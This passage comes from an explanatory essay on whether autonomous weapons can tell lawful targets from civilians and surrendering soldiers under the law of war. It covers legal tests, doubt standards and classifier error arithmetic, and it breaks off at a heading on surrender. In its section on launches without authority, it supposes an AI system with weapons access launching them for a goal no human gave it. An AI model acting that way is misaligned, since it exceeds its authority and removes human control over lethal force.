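# Could AI systems judge who is a lawful target in war if no human commander chose to deploy them?

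## What the question asks, and the rules behind it

An autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, requires anyone who attacks a person to establish first that the person is a lawful target. Suppose a drone is circling over a country road in a war zone, and its camera picks up a man carrying a rifle towards a village. The software on board compares the image with a stored description of an enemy fighter, finds a match and fires. No operator is watching the video, and nobody reviews the strike beforehand.

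The man may have been an enemy soldier, a herdsman guarding his animals, a village policeman, or a soldier coming in to surrender with his rifle held over his head. The law permits an attack on the enemy soldier who is still fighting and ordinarily protects the others. Whether software can make that judgement well enough is a separate question from whether anything changes when no commander chose to send the drone, but much of the public argument about killer robots treats them as one.

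### What makes a weapon autonomous

A Pentagon directive of November 2012, quoted at the time by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), defined an autonomous weapon as one that can "select and engage targets" after activation with no more input from an operator. The 2023 reissue of the directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, covers such weapons from design and testing through to use in the field. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) first published in October 2025, uses nearly the same definition. It explains that, after activation, the weapon's sensors measure such things as heat, shape, speed or sound, and the weapon applies force when the readings match a stored target profile, such as the radar signature of a type of tank. The person who activated the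 weapon does not know who or what will set it off, or exactly when and where.

A weapon can fit the ICRC's definition without using AI. A landmine does, and so does the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that has defended warships for decades by finding and shooting down incoming missiles according to criteria its operator sets.

With a remotely piloted drone such as the American MQ-9 Reaper, a crew on the ground watches the video, picks the target and releases the missile. Even if the aircraft steers itself or keeps its sights locked on a vehicle the crew has chosen, it does not count as autonomous, because a human selected the target. A decision-support system, such as the US military's Maven Smart System, analyses data and recommends courses of action. It applies no force itself, and people decide what to do with its recommendations.

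The boundaries between these categories are less clear than the examples suggest. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (July 2026), people routinely confuse semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and fully autonomous weapons. For years, states also had no agreed international definition of lethal autonomous weapons, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* noted. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that in September 2026, 128 countries accepted a text that includes one, though the text is so far only a step towards possible treaty talks.

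Weapons whose targets a human has partly chosen were an awkward case for the negotiators. The expert group's earlier draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (CCW GGE on LAWS, 2025), keeps a weapon in the category even if an operator sets the parameters of the target. According to an automatic, unofficial United Nations transcript, the chair later made a finer distinction. If the people planning an attack have picked out a particular enemy formation, they have determined the targets, but if they name only a class of targets and the system determines which members to attack, the weapon remains in the category. The drone over the road fits the second case, because it was given only the class "enemy fighter" and its software picked the man.

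That drone also goes beyond what militaries ordinarily do with such weapons. The ICRC reports that militaries typically aim them at missiles, radars and warships, mostly where no civilians are present and almost always with an operator who can intervene. It is uncertain whether an autonomous weapon has already killed people it selected itself. A UN panel of experts described a possible case in Libya in a March 2021 report, and in June 2026 a senior figure in Ukraine's defence industry told *New Scientist* that drones with no human oversight had killed soldiers two years earlier. Neither account is proven, and public information often leaves the degree of human involvement in an attack unclear, as the Turkish broadcaster A News observed in an explainer.

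### Three rules on attacks

Most of the relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Some states, including the United States and Turkey, have not joined it, though the United States accepts many of its rules as customary law that binds everyone.

Distinction is the rule that an attacker may direct attacks only at lawful targets, never at civilians or civilian objects. Civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in hostilities. Fighters gain that protection when they are *hors de combat*, meaning out of the fight through surrender, capture, wounds or sickness.

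Proportionality concerns the civilians near a target. Suppose the man on the road really is an enemy soldier and a school bus is passing him. The rule forbids an attack if the attacker should expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The test is what the attacker could foresee, and there is no fixed ratio of civilian deaths to military gain. Killing the same soldier might justify a small risk to bystanders on one day and none on another, depending on what his death would achieve.

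Precautions are the steps an attacker must take to get the other two judgements right. Under Article 57 of the Protocol, those who plan or decide on an attack have a duty to verify, which means doing everything feasible to check that the target is lawful. They must also choose weapons and methods that reduce harm to civilians, and someone must call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is protected or the harm would be excessive. A Reaper's crew can call off an attack before launching the missile, but the only late check on the drone over the road is whatever its designers built in and its user left switched on.

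A strike has to satisfy all of these. Correctly recognising the man as an enemy soldier is enough to satisfy distinction, provided he is not *hors de combat*, but it does not establish that the strike is lawful given the bus.

### "Lawful target" and "lawful combatant"

The question is whether a machine can recognise a lawful target. People often ask instead whether it can recognise a "lawful combatant", which is the wrong test. Additional Protocol I defines combatants as members of a warring state's armed forces, other than medical staff and chaplains, and gives them a legal right to fight. That right matters most after capture, when a combatant becomes a prisoner of war and the captor may not prosecute him merely for having fought.

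Before a strike, the attacker needs to know whether the law allows an attack on this person now, which is a different question from whether he is a combatant. A soldier lying unconscious beside the road is a combatant and had the right to fight, but it is unlawful to attack him. A farmer firing a mortar from his yard has no such right, but his government's enemies may shoot him while he does it. In a civil war the rebels have no combatant status, since most states treat rebellion as a crime, yet the law does not make them immune from attack. A machine that recognised combatants perfectly and attacked on that basis would kill the unconscious soldier and ignore the farmer.

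The key term is "lawful target", which covers objects such as tanks and radars as well as people. Whether a person is a lawful target depends on their status, conduct and circumstances, and the answer can change within seconds.

### What people fear about "killbots"

The public debate took shape in 2012 and 2013. A 2012 Human Rights Watch report distinguished three kinds of weapons: those with a human in the loop, who must start each attack; those with a human on the loop, who can only override the weapon; and those with no human in the loop. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots formed in 2013. States began discussing autonomous weapons at the UN in 2014, and in 2015 more than 1,000 AI experts signed an open letter warning of an arms race. The campaign now wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and restrictions on the rest.

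The word "killbot" carries at least three separate claims:

1. The machine cannot tell a lawful target from anyone else.
2. No human decides on the killing.
3. The machine serves the wrong people.

The claim about telling targets apart is largely factual, and better sensors and software could weaken it. The ICRC gives the example of a soldier laying down his weapon and raising his hands. A sensor may have trouble distinguishing his movements from those of a soldier about to shoulder a weapon and fire. Engineers can work on that problem, but the ICRC also holds that judgements about a person's status depend on context and values and are hard to reduce to a formula. If that is right, more data will not fully solve the problem.

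Someone who thinks a human must decide on each killing and answer for it will not be persuaded by a test in which a drone is more accurate than a tired nineteen-year-old soldier. The ICRC holds a legal version of this view, that humans must determine whether an attack is lawful and cannot delegate this to a machine process.

A separate concern is whom the machine serves. According to A News, the UN human rights office has warned that autonomous weapons that target people could spread to armed groups and criminal organisations. Accuracy may make this danger worse. A ruler who wants to kill a protest's organisers but not the crowd around them has more use for a drone that recognises people reliably. An officer's approval of each strike offers little protection if the officer is loyal to that ruler.

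So a remedy for one of these fears can leave the others standing.

### Three ways for a commander to be missing

Ordinarily, a commander activates an autonomous weapon, which then selects the individual target. The commander chooses which weapon to use, where and when to use it, and what kind of target it may attack. This is the deployment decision, and US policy attaches duties to it. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapon System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) reports that commanders and operators who authorise, direct or carry out the use of such weapons must take appropriate care and follow the law of war and the applicable rules of engagement. Although the commander doesn't choose the individual person the weapon fires at, an investigator can ask an identifiable commander why they chose the conditions under which it would fire.

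"No human decided" is thus an imprecise description even of a fully autonomous weapon. It is more accurate when no commander chose to deploy the weapon either, but "no commander chose" can mean three things, and an answer for one may not hold for the others.

**A standing order.** An army keeps drones in launch boxes along a border. Months ago a general signed an order under which they take off whenever radar detects vehicles crossing a certain line at night. Nobody makes a decision on the night of the attack, but a human made one earlier, as with a minefield. The ICRC argues that an attack by an autonomous weapon begins when a human activates it, and notes that under the treaty rules on mines, several duties likewise arise when the mine is laid. By that reasoning, the general, or whoever armed the boxes, activated the weapon. The main difference from an ordinary deployment is the delay between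 the decision and the attack. The longer the order stands, the less the general can know about who will be on the road when the drones arrive.

In a delegated launch, a headquarters puts an AI system in charge of a sector and the drones in it. The system reads the sensor feeds and decides whether to launch, when, and against what. A human chose the system but did not make the deployment decision. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, responds to a June 2026 presidential memorandum that ordered an update of the Pentagon's directive within 90 days. It argues that software which decides when and what to strike is itself a weapon system, as much as the drone that delivers the explosive. If this is right, the officer who switched on the software did activate a weapon, though one far larger than a single drone, with possible strikes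 that are far harder to foresee.

The ICRC writes in its paper that the decision to launch is "always made by a human". That is a fair description of the weapons now in service, but it cannot settle the case where a program activates the weapon, because the ICRC's definition assumes that a human does. The ICRC's view that nobody may delegate the legal judgement is relevant to that case, but it is a claim about what the law requires, not about what armies are able to build.

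**A launch without authority.** No order covers the launch, and nobody handed the decision over. A plain fault could cause this. The 2012 US directive, as FAS quoted it, listed malfunctions and software coding errors among the failures that could lead to unintended engagements. An AI system with access to weapons might also launch them in pursuit of a goal that no human gave it. (Hacking is a different matter. If an enemy takes over the drone and sends it, a human has chosen the deployment, and the trouble is who that human is.)

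The law of war hardly applies to a launch that no one authorised. The ICRC observes that states and armed groups are abstractions, so the law works through what people decide and do. The Protocol addresses some of its precautions to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and no person fits that description in an unauthorised launch. The people who armed the system may still have failed in a duty, but it would be a duty to keep the weapon under control, since none of them made a judgement about the man on the road.

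## What must be decided before a person may be attacked

The camera over the country road might send back a single picture of a man in a dark coat, with a rifle slung on his shoulder, walking towards the village at dusk. He could be any of at least four kinds of person.

- The soldier serves in the enemy army and is walking to his post. He has put a civilian coat on over his uniform because the evening is cold.
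- The herdsman owns a rifle because of thieves, and he is looking for two lost goats.
- The ambusher is a villager who belongs to no army or armed group. He is on his way to join some neighbours who plan to fire on a supply convoy.
- The surrendering soldier has telephoned the army that flies the drone and arranged to give himself up at its checkpoint in the village. The officer who took the call told him to bring his rifle.

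The law of war permits attacks on a soldier, and on a civilian who joins an ambush, but only while the civilian is taking part in it. It forbids attacks on a herdsman or a surrendering soldier. To tell these people apart, an attacker has to work out who a person is, what he is doing and whether he has regained protection, and then decide how much doubt is acceptable.

### Who the man is

In a war between states, the starting point is Article 43 of Additional Protocol I, which defines a state's armed forces as all the organised forces, groups and units under a command responsible to that state. Membership is enough to make a person a lawful target. The ICRC's *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* (Melzer, 2009) explains that members of regular forces are not civilians, whatever their job or conduct. The enemy may therefore attack an army cook as well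 as a rifleman, and may attack the soldier on the road even though he is only walking.

The soldier's coat does not change this, because fighters who hide what they are do not become civilians, though they may lose the right to prisoner-of-war status if captured. Melzer points out that it would make little sense to give fighters more protection for failing to distinguish themselves from the civilian population.

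Membership in the armed forces ends when a soldier leaves active duty and returns to civilian life, even if he remains a reservist. A week after his discharge, the same man would be a civilian, even with the same coat and rifle. A village policeman is ordinarily a civilian unless the state has incorporated his unit into its armed forces.

Medical staff and chaplains are the main exception. They belong to the armed forces, but the enemy must not attack them unless they commit harmful acts outside their medical or religious role. The Geneva Conventions allow medics to carry weapons to defend themselves and their patients, so someone in uniform carrying a rifle is not necessarily a lawful target.

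Status is harder to establish in a civil war. Government soldiers are still lawful targets because they belong to the armed forces, but rebels have no combatant status, and they seldom join their groups formally or wear a consistent uniform. People may be attached to a group by choice, by force, or through clan and family. Melzer therefore counts a person as a member of an armed group only if their continuing job is to take a direct part in the fighting, which he calls a "continuous combat function". This includes people who prepare or command attacks, and recruits whom the group has trained and equipped to fight, even before their first attack. Recruiters, financiers, propagandists and arms smugglers remain civilians unless they also fight.

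One result is an imbalance in which the army's cook is a lawful target but the rebels' cook is not. The United States defines the group more widely. Its *Law of War Manual* treats people as open to attack if they are formally or functionally part of a hostile armed group, so the test is not only whether their own job is to fight. *Totality of the Circumstances* (Krebsbach, 2017) contrasts the two approaches and notes that the ICRC is a private organisation, whereas the United States had by then been at war continuously for more than fifteen years, which may explain some of the difference.

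If the man on the road keeps the rebels' accounts and carries the rifle for his own safety, he is a civilian under the ICRC's approach but may well be a lawful target under the American one. An attacker who knew everything about him would still have to choose between the two readings of the law. The American reading avoids the imbalance between the two cooks, but it relies more on affiliation. Melzer warns that tests based on abstract affiliation or family ties are prone to error and abuse.

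### What he is doing

The herdsman and the ambusher are both civilians. They differ in whether they directly participate in hostilities, a concept no treaty defines. Between 2003 and 2008, the ICRC held five meetings on the question, each with 40 to 50 legal experts from armed forces, governments, universities and other organisations. Melzer's guidance came out of those meetings. It gives the ICRC's own view, which not all the experts shared, and it does not bind states.

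The guidance sets three conditions, and an act must meet all of them:

1. **Threshold of harm.** The act must be likely to harm a side's military operations or capacity. Failing that, it must be likely to kill or injure protected people or destroy protected objects.
2. **Direct causation.** The harm must follow in one causal step, either from the act itself or from a coordinated operation of which the act is an integral part.
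3. **Belligerent nexus.** This is the link to the conflict. The act must be designed to cause the harm in support of one side and to the detriment of another.

The threshold for military harm is low. Clearing the enemy's mines or tapping its high command's telephones meets it, but refusing to act as an informer does not. Cutting off a town's electricity meets it only if the cut has military effects, however much the town suffers.

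The causation requirement excludes far more people. A civilian who drives ammunition to a firing position at the front is taking a direct part in hostilities, but one who drives it from the factory to a port is not. The enemy may still attack the truck on its way to the port, but must count the driver's probable death as civilian harm when judging proportionality. Direct participation does not depend on whether a person's contribution is necessary. An army cannot fight without food, yet the people who supply it do not participate directly, whereas one of several lookouts at an ambush does, even if the ambush would have succeeded without him.

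The ambusher meets all three conditions. He and his neighbours are likely to kill soldiers or destroy supplies, their shots would cause that harm directly, and they are acting for one side against the other. He has not fired yet, but the guidance treats the journey to a specific attack as part of the attack.

Suppose the herdsman came across a thief while looking for goats and shot him. He would have directly caused serious harm, but he would still be a civilian with full protection from attack, because the shooting had nothing to do with the war. He would also keep that protection if he fired at soldiers who were looting his house or trying to murder his family. Melzer reasons that if civilians lost their protection by defending themselves in this way, an unlawful attack on them would become lawful as soon as they resisted. Melzer also excludes riots and violent demonstrations whose main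 purpose is to express dissatisfaction with the authorities. The police may have to respond to them, but the rioters do not become lawful targets.

#### The stolen weapons

The ICRC illustrates the link to the conflict with a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. If he steals them to help the other side, he is taking a direct part in hostilities, and the base's defenders may attack him for as long as that lasts. He is a criminal but keeps his protection from attack if he steals them for personal gain, even though camera footage of the two thefts could be identical.

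In the 2009 guidance, Melzer separates the purpose of an act, which shows in its design, from the private motives of the people taking part. The defenders need to judge only the purpose of the theft, not the thief's motives. The experts agreed almost unanimously that an attacker cannot reliably establish motives in a split-second decision. So a civilian whom rebels have forced to fight may lose protection from attack, and so may a child who takes part. A driver who does not know there is a bomb in his van keeps his protection, because he is not knowingly doing anything hostile.

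The base's defenders therefore need evidence of where the weapons are going. They might know that rebels are waiting in a truck outside, or that earlier thefts ended up in the local market. This evidence is objective, and someone could in principle collect it, but a picture of a man climbing a fence with a crate would not show it.

#### Objections to the test

The guidance has had critics since it appeared, including Schmitt (2012), and some of the disagreements, such as one about roadside bombs, go back to the expert meetings. According to the guidance, planting or detonating a bomb causes harm directly, while assembling it in a workshop only builds up the capacity to cause harm. Some of the experts thought that building such a bomb could sometimes amount to preparing a particular attack. Their point has force, because an army that is losing soldiers to these bombs gains little from being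 allowed to attack the people who plant them if the bomb-makers can go on working.

The experts also disagreed about whether civilians who volunteer as human shields are participating directly in hostilities. Melzer holds that they may be if they physically obstruct troops, for instance by giving fighters cover in a street battle. He says they are not if they stand beside a bunker to deter an air strike, because the obstacle they create is legal rather than physical.

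Other experts worried that the test was too permissive because an army could read "adversely affecting" military operations as permission to kill civilians without any military need. To address this, the guidance separately recommends that the force used against a lawful target not exceed what is actually necessary for a legitimate military purpose. If soldiers at the checkpoint could safely arrest the ambusher as he walked past, that would count against a strike.

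### When his protection stops and starts

The treaties suspend a civilian's protection only "for such time" as he takes part, so the ambusher's protection changes during the evening. He loses it when he sets out, or possibly earlier if he spends the afternoon preparing for this particular attack. General preparation, such as buying a rifle for future use, is not enough. After the attack, he remains a lawful target on the way home while his return is still part of the operation. Once he has hidden the rifle and gone back to his ordinary life, he has full civilian protection again, although the police may arrest him and a court may try him.

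Critics call this a revolving door, because a man who fights every night cannot lawfully be attacked the next morning, and the soldiers he fights have to wait until he picks up his rifle again. In a 2006 judgment that Melzer cites, Israel's Supreme Court refused to accept this for a civilian who has made a terrorist organisation his "home" and carries out a chain of attacks. The court regarded his rests between attacks as preparation for the next one, so he is a lawful target throughout.

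Melzer replies that an attacker who finds a civilian at home cannot reliably tell whether he has fought repeatedly and intends to fight again. Armies that acted on such guesses would kill people who had never fought. He also limits the problem by treating organised fighters who have a continuous combat function as lawful targets between attacks as well as during them. The disagreement therefore matters most for people like the ambusher, who fight now and then without belonging to a group. For them Melzer's position seems safer, but it puts the soldiers on the other side at real risk.

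### Surrender, wounds and capture

The soldier and the surrendering soldier belong to the same army, and neither is fighting, but Article 41 of the Protocol protects the one who is surrendering. It forbids attacks on anyone whom the attacker recognises, or in the circumstances should recognise, as *hors de combat*. A soldier is *hors de combat* once he is in the enemy's power, or earlier if he clearly expresses an intention to surrender. Either way, he loses the protection if he commits a hostile act or tries to escape.

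The surrendering soldier expressed his intention by telephone. The army that flies the drone took the call, so it should recognise his surrender even if the drone's own unit never heard about it. If he had decided to surrender but told nobody, he could still be attacked. A soldier who stops fighting for the night or retreats has not surrendered. Melzer describes a fighter's return from an attack as a military withdrawal and warns against confusing it with surrender.

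There is no single agreed way to surrender, and states disagree even about the white flag, the best-known sign. The ICRC reports that Belgium, Cameroon, France and the Dominican Republic regard it as a sign of surrender, while Canada, Côte d'Ivoire and the United States take it to mean that the other side wants to negotiate. An older rule protects an authorised envoy who comes forward under a white flag, so the difference may matter less for him than for the soldiers behind him. If one of them waves a white flag from a trench, a French officer might conclude that the soldiers there are surrendering. An American officer might conclude that they want to talk and remain lawful targets until they do more to show that they are surrendering.

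An injury protects a soldier from attack only if it leaves him unable to defend himself. A soldier with a broken leg who keeps shooting is a lawful target. The ICRC notes that wounded soldiers may lie unconscious, gesture incoherently from pain, or move towards the enemy's lines to surrender and get medical care. From a distance, a soldier approaching to surrender could look as if he were attacking.

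### How sure the attacker must be

An attacker will often be unable to rule out that the person is a herdsman. Article 50 of the Protocol provides that, in case of doubt, a person counts as a civilian. Melzer applies the same presumption when it is unclear whether a civilian is taking a direct part in hostilities. But if any doubt were enough to prohibit an attack, armies could hardly ever attack anyone out of uniform, so the question is how much doubt the law allows.

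Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, compares the answers in military manuals and legal commentaries:

| Source | Standard |
|---|---|
| ICRC commentary on the Protocol | Even "slight doubt" obliges the attacker to seek more information |
| United Kingdom | The person gets the benefit of the doubt only if the doubt is "substantial" |
| Norway | It must be more likely than not that the person is a lawful target |
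| France and Spain | "Reasonable certainty" |
| United States | An honest and genuine belief, held in good faith and resting on more than "mere speculation" |

If intelligence officers judge, from everything they know, that there is a 60 per cent chance that the man on the road is an enemy fighter, the Norwegian standard would allow an attack. The French and Spanish standards presumably would not, and a 40 per cent chance that he is a civilian looks like "substantial" doubt under the British one. The American standard is harder to apply to a number because it depends on what the attacker believes and the grounds for that belief. Under the US manual, though, an attacker may not treat someone as a target merely because he is a man of military age. An army that attacked a hundred men on evidence of this strength should expect about forty of them to have been protected civilians.

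Many lawyers reject the "slight doubt" standard as unrealistic, because intelligence in war is rarely complete. Sari goes further and considers it a mistake to look for any fixed threshold. He thinks the certainty required depends on the military advantage at stake and the risks of a mistaken identification. A guard with seconds to stop a truck speeding towards a barracks may have to act on weaker evidence than a drone crew that could watch the man on the road for another hour. This is probably closer to how careful commanders behave than any single percentage, but it gives them no figure to apply and gives investigators a less definite standard to judge them by afterwards.

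The law does not require the attacker to be right about the target. While negotiating the Protocol, states rejected a draft that would have required those planning an attack to "ensure" that its targets were military, and adopted the duty to verify instead. A commander who did everything feasible to verify the target, and reasonably concluded that the herdsman was a soldier, has not necessarily broken the law by killing him, even though he was a civilian.

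### What the picture can settle

An image is sometimes nearly enough to establish a person's status or conduct, as when it shows a man in enemy uniform firing a machine gun, or a farmer loading a mortar in his yard and shelling an army post. A camera can also show raised hands, a dropped rifle or a body lying still, but what these mean depends on what is happening around them.

The four men on the road differ in ways that their picture does not show. To tell the herdsman from the ambusher, an attacker must know where each is going and why. The bookkeeper's status depends on his job in the group and on how the attacker interprets the law, and the surrendering soldier's protection depends on a telephone call. Informants, intercepted calls or a week of watching the village could supply much of this information, and a human with only the picture would need that help as much as a machine would.

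Correct information can also go out of date. An ambusher may stop being a lawful target when he gets home, a soldier when he is discharged, and a wounded man when he loses consciousness. Sari reports that Norway's manual requires an attacker who loses sight of a person to identify him again before attacking.

However, an attacker cannot work out how much doubt to accept by learning more about the man. More information can raise the probability from 60 to 90 per cent, but someone still has to decide whether a one-in-ten chance of killing the herdsman is low enough.

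## How a machine identifies a target, and how often it would be wrong

The software in an autonomous weapon usually gives each person or vehicle it detects a score, and the weapon attacks only if the score passes a threshold. A designer or commander sets the threshold before launch and can make it as high as they like, but the score measures something narrower than the chance that the person or vehicle is a lawful target.

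### From the sensor to the strike

Designs differ, and one neural network often does several of these jobs at once, but a drone that selects its own targets goes through roughly these steps:

1. The camera records the scene as a grid of pixels. Other weapons sense heat, radar reflections or sound.
2. A detector searches the image for anything that might matter, such as the man in the dark coat, and draws a box around it.
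3. A classifier labels the contents of the box "person", "armed person" or "truck". It has learned these labels from thousands of example images that people labelled by hand.
4. The weapon compares the label, and perhaps the object's size, speed or position, with its target profile.
5. If they match, the weapon checks the classifier's confidence score against the threshold.
6. A tracker follows the object from one frame to the next while the drone approaches.
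7. The drone strikes.

Mistakes can happen at every step. Mist may blur the picture, and a tracker that loses the soldier behind a barn may pick up the herdsman who walks out on the other side. The ICRC says a weapon's performance also depends on the design of its target profile, because whatever fits the profile has to be a lawful target in fact. A drone with the profile "man with a rifle" could carry out all seven steps perfectly and still kill the herdsman because he carries a rifle.

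A confidence score of 0.9 for "armed person" means that the picture strongly resembles the armed people in the training images. If the engineers have calibrated the scores well, about nine in ten pictures with that score will show an armed person, at least in conditions like those of the calibration. People can misread the score as a 90 per cent chance that the person is an enemy fighter. It does not measure that, so a commander cannot simply compare it with the "reasonable certainty" that the French and Spanish manuals require.

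Raising the threshold makes the weapon attack fewer herdsmen but miss more soldiers. Reducing both errors at once takes better sensors, better training images or more information about the man.

### Visible features in place of legal tests

No sensor measures whether a person belongs to an army or why they are walking to a village. Designers therefore choose something a sensor can measure that usually goes with being a lawful target. In *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2015) suggests that a robot could treat every human-sized source of body heat within half a metre of a firearm's radar reflection as an enemy soldier.

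*HMD Vision-based Teleoperating UGV and UAV for Hostile Environment using Deep Learning* (2016) describes a cruder version for a remote-controlled ground robot and drone. The software labels anyone with a gun a "probable terrorist" and anyone without one a civilian, and shows the operator a percentage beside each person. The percentage measures only how much the person looks like someone holding a gun, but the operator might take it for the chance that he is a terrorist. The herdsman would score highly, and the ambusher would score close to zero if he hid his rifle under his coat.

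Uniforms make soldiers easier to identify. In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, Nathan Wood (2026) argues that in a war between uniformed armies, a machine mainly needs to tell whether a person's clothing matches the enemy's uniform, about as well as a soldier in the same position could. He thinks machines can already do this. For men firing from a trench, recognizing the uniform solves most of the problem of telling soldiers from civilians.

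Identifying soldiers by their uniforms works less well away from the trench. The soldier on the road has covered his uniform with a civilian coat, so the drone would let him pass, which is a military loss but breaks no law. The dangerous errors are those in which the drone mistakes other people for enemy fighters. An army medic wears much the same uniform as the riflemen he treats. Villagers may wear army jackets because they are cheap and warm, and in a civil war the two sides may have taken their clothing from the same depot.

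Vehicles raise the same problem. Wood notes that both Russia and Ukraine have used civilian vehicles to carry supplies, evacuate the wounded and make rapid assaults. The ICRC warns that if an army sets a weapon to attack the utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over, families fleeing in similar trucks could set it off. An enemy submarine is a much easier target to describe, since its shape and sound differ from those of a merchant ship and it doesn't switch between military and civilian use.

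#### Unfamiliar conditions

A classifier can also fail on objects it usually recognises when the setting changes. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) used a ready-made image model to sort military vehicles in three publicly available videos from Ukraine into types such as armoured personnel carriers, trucks and self-propelled artillery. The model was right 81 per cent of the time on one video, 88 per cent on another and 45 per cent on the third. The researchers attribute the difference to video quality.

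The test was small, using 289 cropped images of vehicles and none of people, and the researchers were not trying to build the best possible classifier. An army would presumably train its own model on better material. But someone who had tried this model only on the two easier videos would have expected it to be right more than four times in five, with no warning that its accuracy would drop.

The enemy will also try to create unfamiliar conditions. Soldiers who learn what features a target profile contains can hide those features, imitate something harmless, or put a decoy where they want the weapon to strike. The ICRC lists hacking, false signals and other countermeasures among the reasons autonomous weapons are less reliable in war than in peacetime. Decoys can be simple. *Engagement-Aware Agentic Pursuit-Evasion* (2026) reports a simulation of drone defence in which all three AI models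 that could read images misjudged pictures of civilian drones at least once.

#### One mistake, many copies

Soldiers also misidentify targets, but their mistakes vary from one soldier to another. If a tired sentry mistakes a shepherd's crook for a rifle, the sentry at the next post may see it correctly. If an army loads the same classifier onto 500 drones, they all share the same weakness, and shepherds across the province are at risk until someone notices the pattern. Checking one drone's identification against another's adds little if both run the same software.

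Because the drones all run copies of the same software, engineers who find a fault can correct it on every drone in an afternoon. No army can retrain all its sentries that quickly. But engineers can correct only the faults they hear about, and a drone that destroys itself and its target leaves little evidence that it mistook a shepherd's crook for a rifle.

### Where the weapon is sent

Even a classifier whose error rates never changed would be safer in some places than in others. Three quantities determine how often the people it flags are lawful targets. The detection rate, *s*, is the share of lawful targets that it flags. The false-alarm rate, *f*, is the share of everyone else that it flags by mistake. The share of lawful targets among all the people it looks at is *p*. Among the people it flags, the share who really are lawful targets is then:

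*sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

The top of the fraction counts the people flagged rightly, and the bottom adds those flagged wrongly.

Suppose a drone scans 1,000 people, flags 95 per cent of the fighters among them and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the civilians. These numbers do not describe any real weapon. The table compares the results in a village, where 20 of the 1,000 people are fighters, and in a front-line district that most civilians have left, where 500 are fighters.

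| | Village | Front-line district |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters present | 20 | 500 |
| Fighters flagged | 19 | 475 |
| Civilians flagged | about 20 | 10 |
| Share of flagged people who are fighters | 49% | 98% |

Both columns use the same classifier. In the village, about half the people it flags are civilians, because there are so many more civilians to misidentify. A weapon that attacked everyone it flagged there would narrowly fail even Norway's more-likely-than-not test. In the front-line district, the same weapon would pass most of the tests in the military manuals, to the extent that those tests can be judged by numbers.

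A manufacturer could truthfully advertise this classifier as 98 per cent accurate in the village, since it labels about 979 of the 1,000 people correctly. A broken classifier that labelled everyone a civilian would do slightly better, with 980 correct. In the front-line district the accuracy falls to 96.5 per cent, although the weapon is far safer there. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whom a weapon would kill, and a buyer should ask for the detection rate and the false-alarm rate separately.

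Better software could make up for the small proportion of fighters in the village. With the same detection rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2 per cent to about 0.04 per cent, or one civilian in 2,500 wrongly flagged, for 98 per cent of the people flagged there to be fighters. The existing software would achieve the same result if the drone were sent to the front-line district instead.

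The calculation probably makes the drone look more accurate than it would be by treating the false-alarm rate as a fixed property of the classifier. Developers may have measured that rate on city pedestrians, hardly any of whom carry anything that looks like a rifle. In a village of armed herdsmen, the rate could be many times higher.

If the drone checked the same villagers every day for a month, and its errors on different days were unrelated, it would flag about 45 per cent of the civilians at least once. In practice the errors would be related, since the man with the crook would look like a rifleman every morning. Fewer civilians would therefore be at risk, but the same ones would be at risk every day.

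A human sentry also has a detection rate and a false-alarm rate, and he too has more chances to be wrong in a village full of civilians. But he can ask a neighbour who a man is, or wait to see whether the man is herding goats. A drone can do something similar only if its designers have given it another source of information and a rule for waiting.

### Published tests on people

Published tests mostly measure something simpler than how well a machine detects soldiers and civilians in a real war, which would be the best evidence. Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, tested eight families of ready-made detectors on 3,316 frames of footage from military sites in France and Norway. The footage was not public, so none of the detectors could have been trained on it.

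The researchers scored the detectors by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds objects, avoids false alarms and places its boxes accurately. The detectors scored highest on people who filled a large part of the picture, with some above 60. None reached 10 on small objects seen from the air, the view that matters most for the drone over the road.

The measure penalises a box that is slightly out of place, so a score of 10 does not mean that a detector missed nine people out of ten. The researchers found that some detectors lost points for leaving a tank's gun barrel outside the box, which would hardly matter in battle. None of the detectors had trained on military footage, and Liezenga and colleagues conclude that such training remains crucial.

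Other training did not always help. Extra training on drone footage of Chinese cities raised one detector's score on aerial views from 17.5 to 27.1, on a more lenient version of the measure, but lowered its score on ground-level views from 26.9 to 18.9.

Detection is difficult partly because people appear small in the image. The detectors worked on images of 640 by 640 pixels. If an image that size covered 100 metres of road, each pixel would span about 16 centimetres, which is wider than a rifle. A camera can zoom in on a person, but then the image shows less of the road and of anyone walking beside them.

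For the legal question, the labels matter more than the scores. The detectors had only two labels, "person" and "vehicle", and "vehicle" covered both tanks and family cars. A detector with a perfect score in this test would have given the soldier, the herdsman, the ambusher and the surrendering soldier the same label, "person". Liezenga and colleagues note that a human operator would still have to assess the threat.

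#### Protective signs

Software can detect reasons not to attack more easily than it can identify lawful targets. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) shows a standard detector picking out the red crosses on the tents and trucks of a mobile military hospital. It describes recognising protected symbols, basic signs of surrender and perhaps people who are *hors de combat* as ranging from easy to difficult, "but not impossible".

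One demonstration doesn't provide an error rate. But seeing a red cross that isn't there is a less harmful error, because the army loses a target and nobody dies by mistake. A designer can therefore make the software hold fire on weak evidence and attack only on strong evidence. This doesn't help a medic in a ditch whose armband is out of sight, and it gives the enemy a reason to paint red crosses on ammunition trucks, which the law forbids.

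#### Surrender

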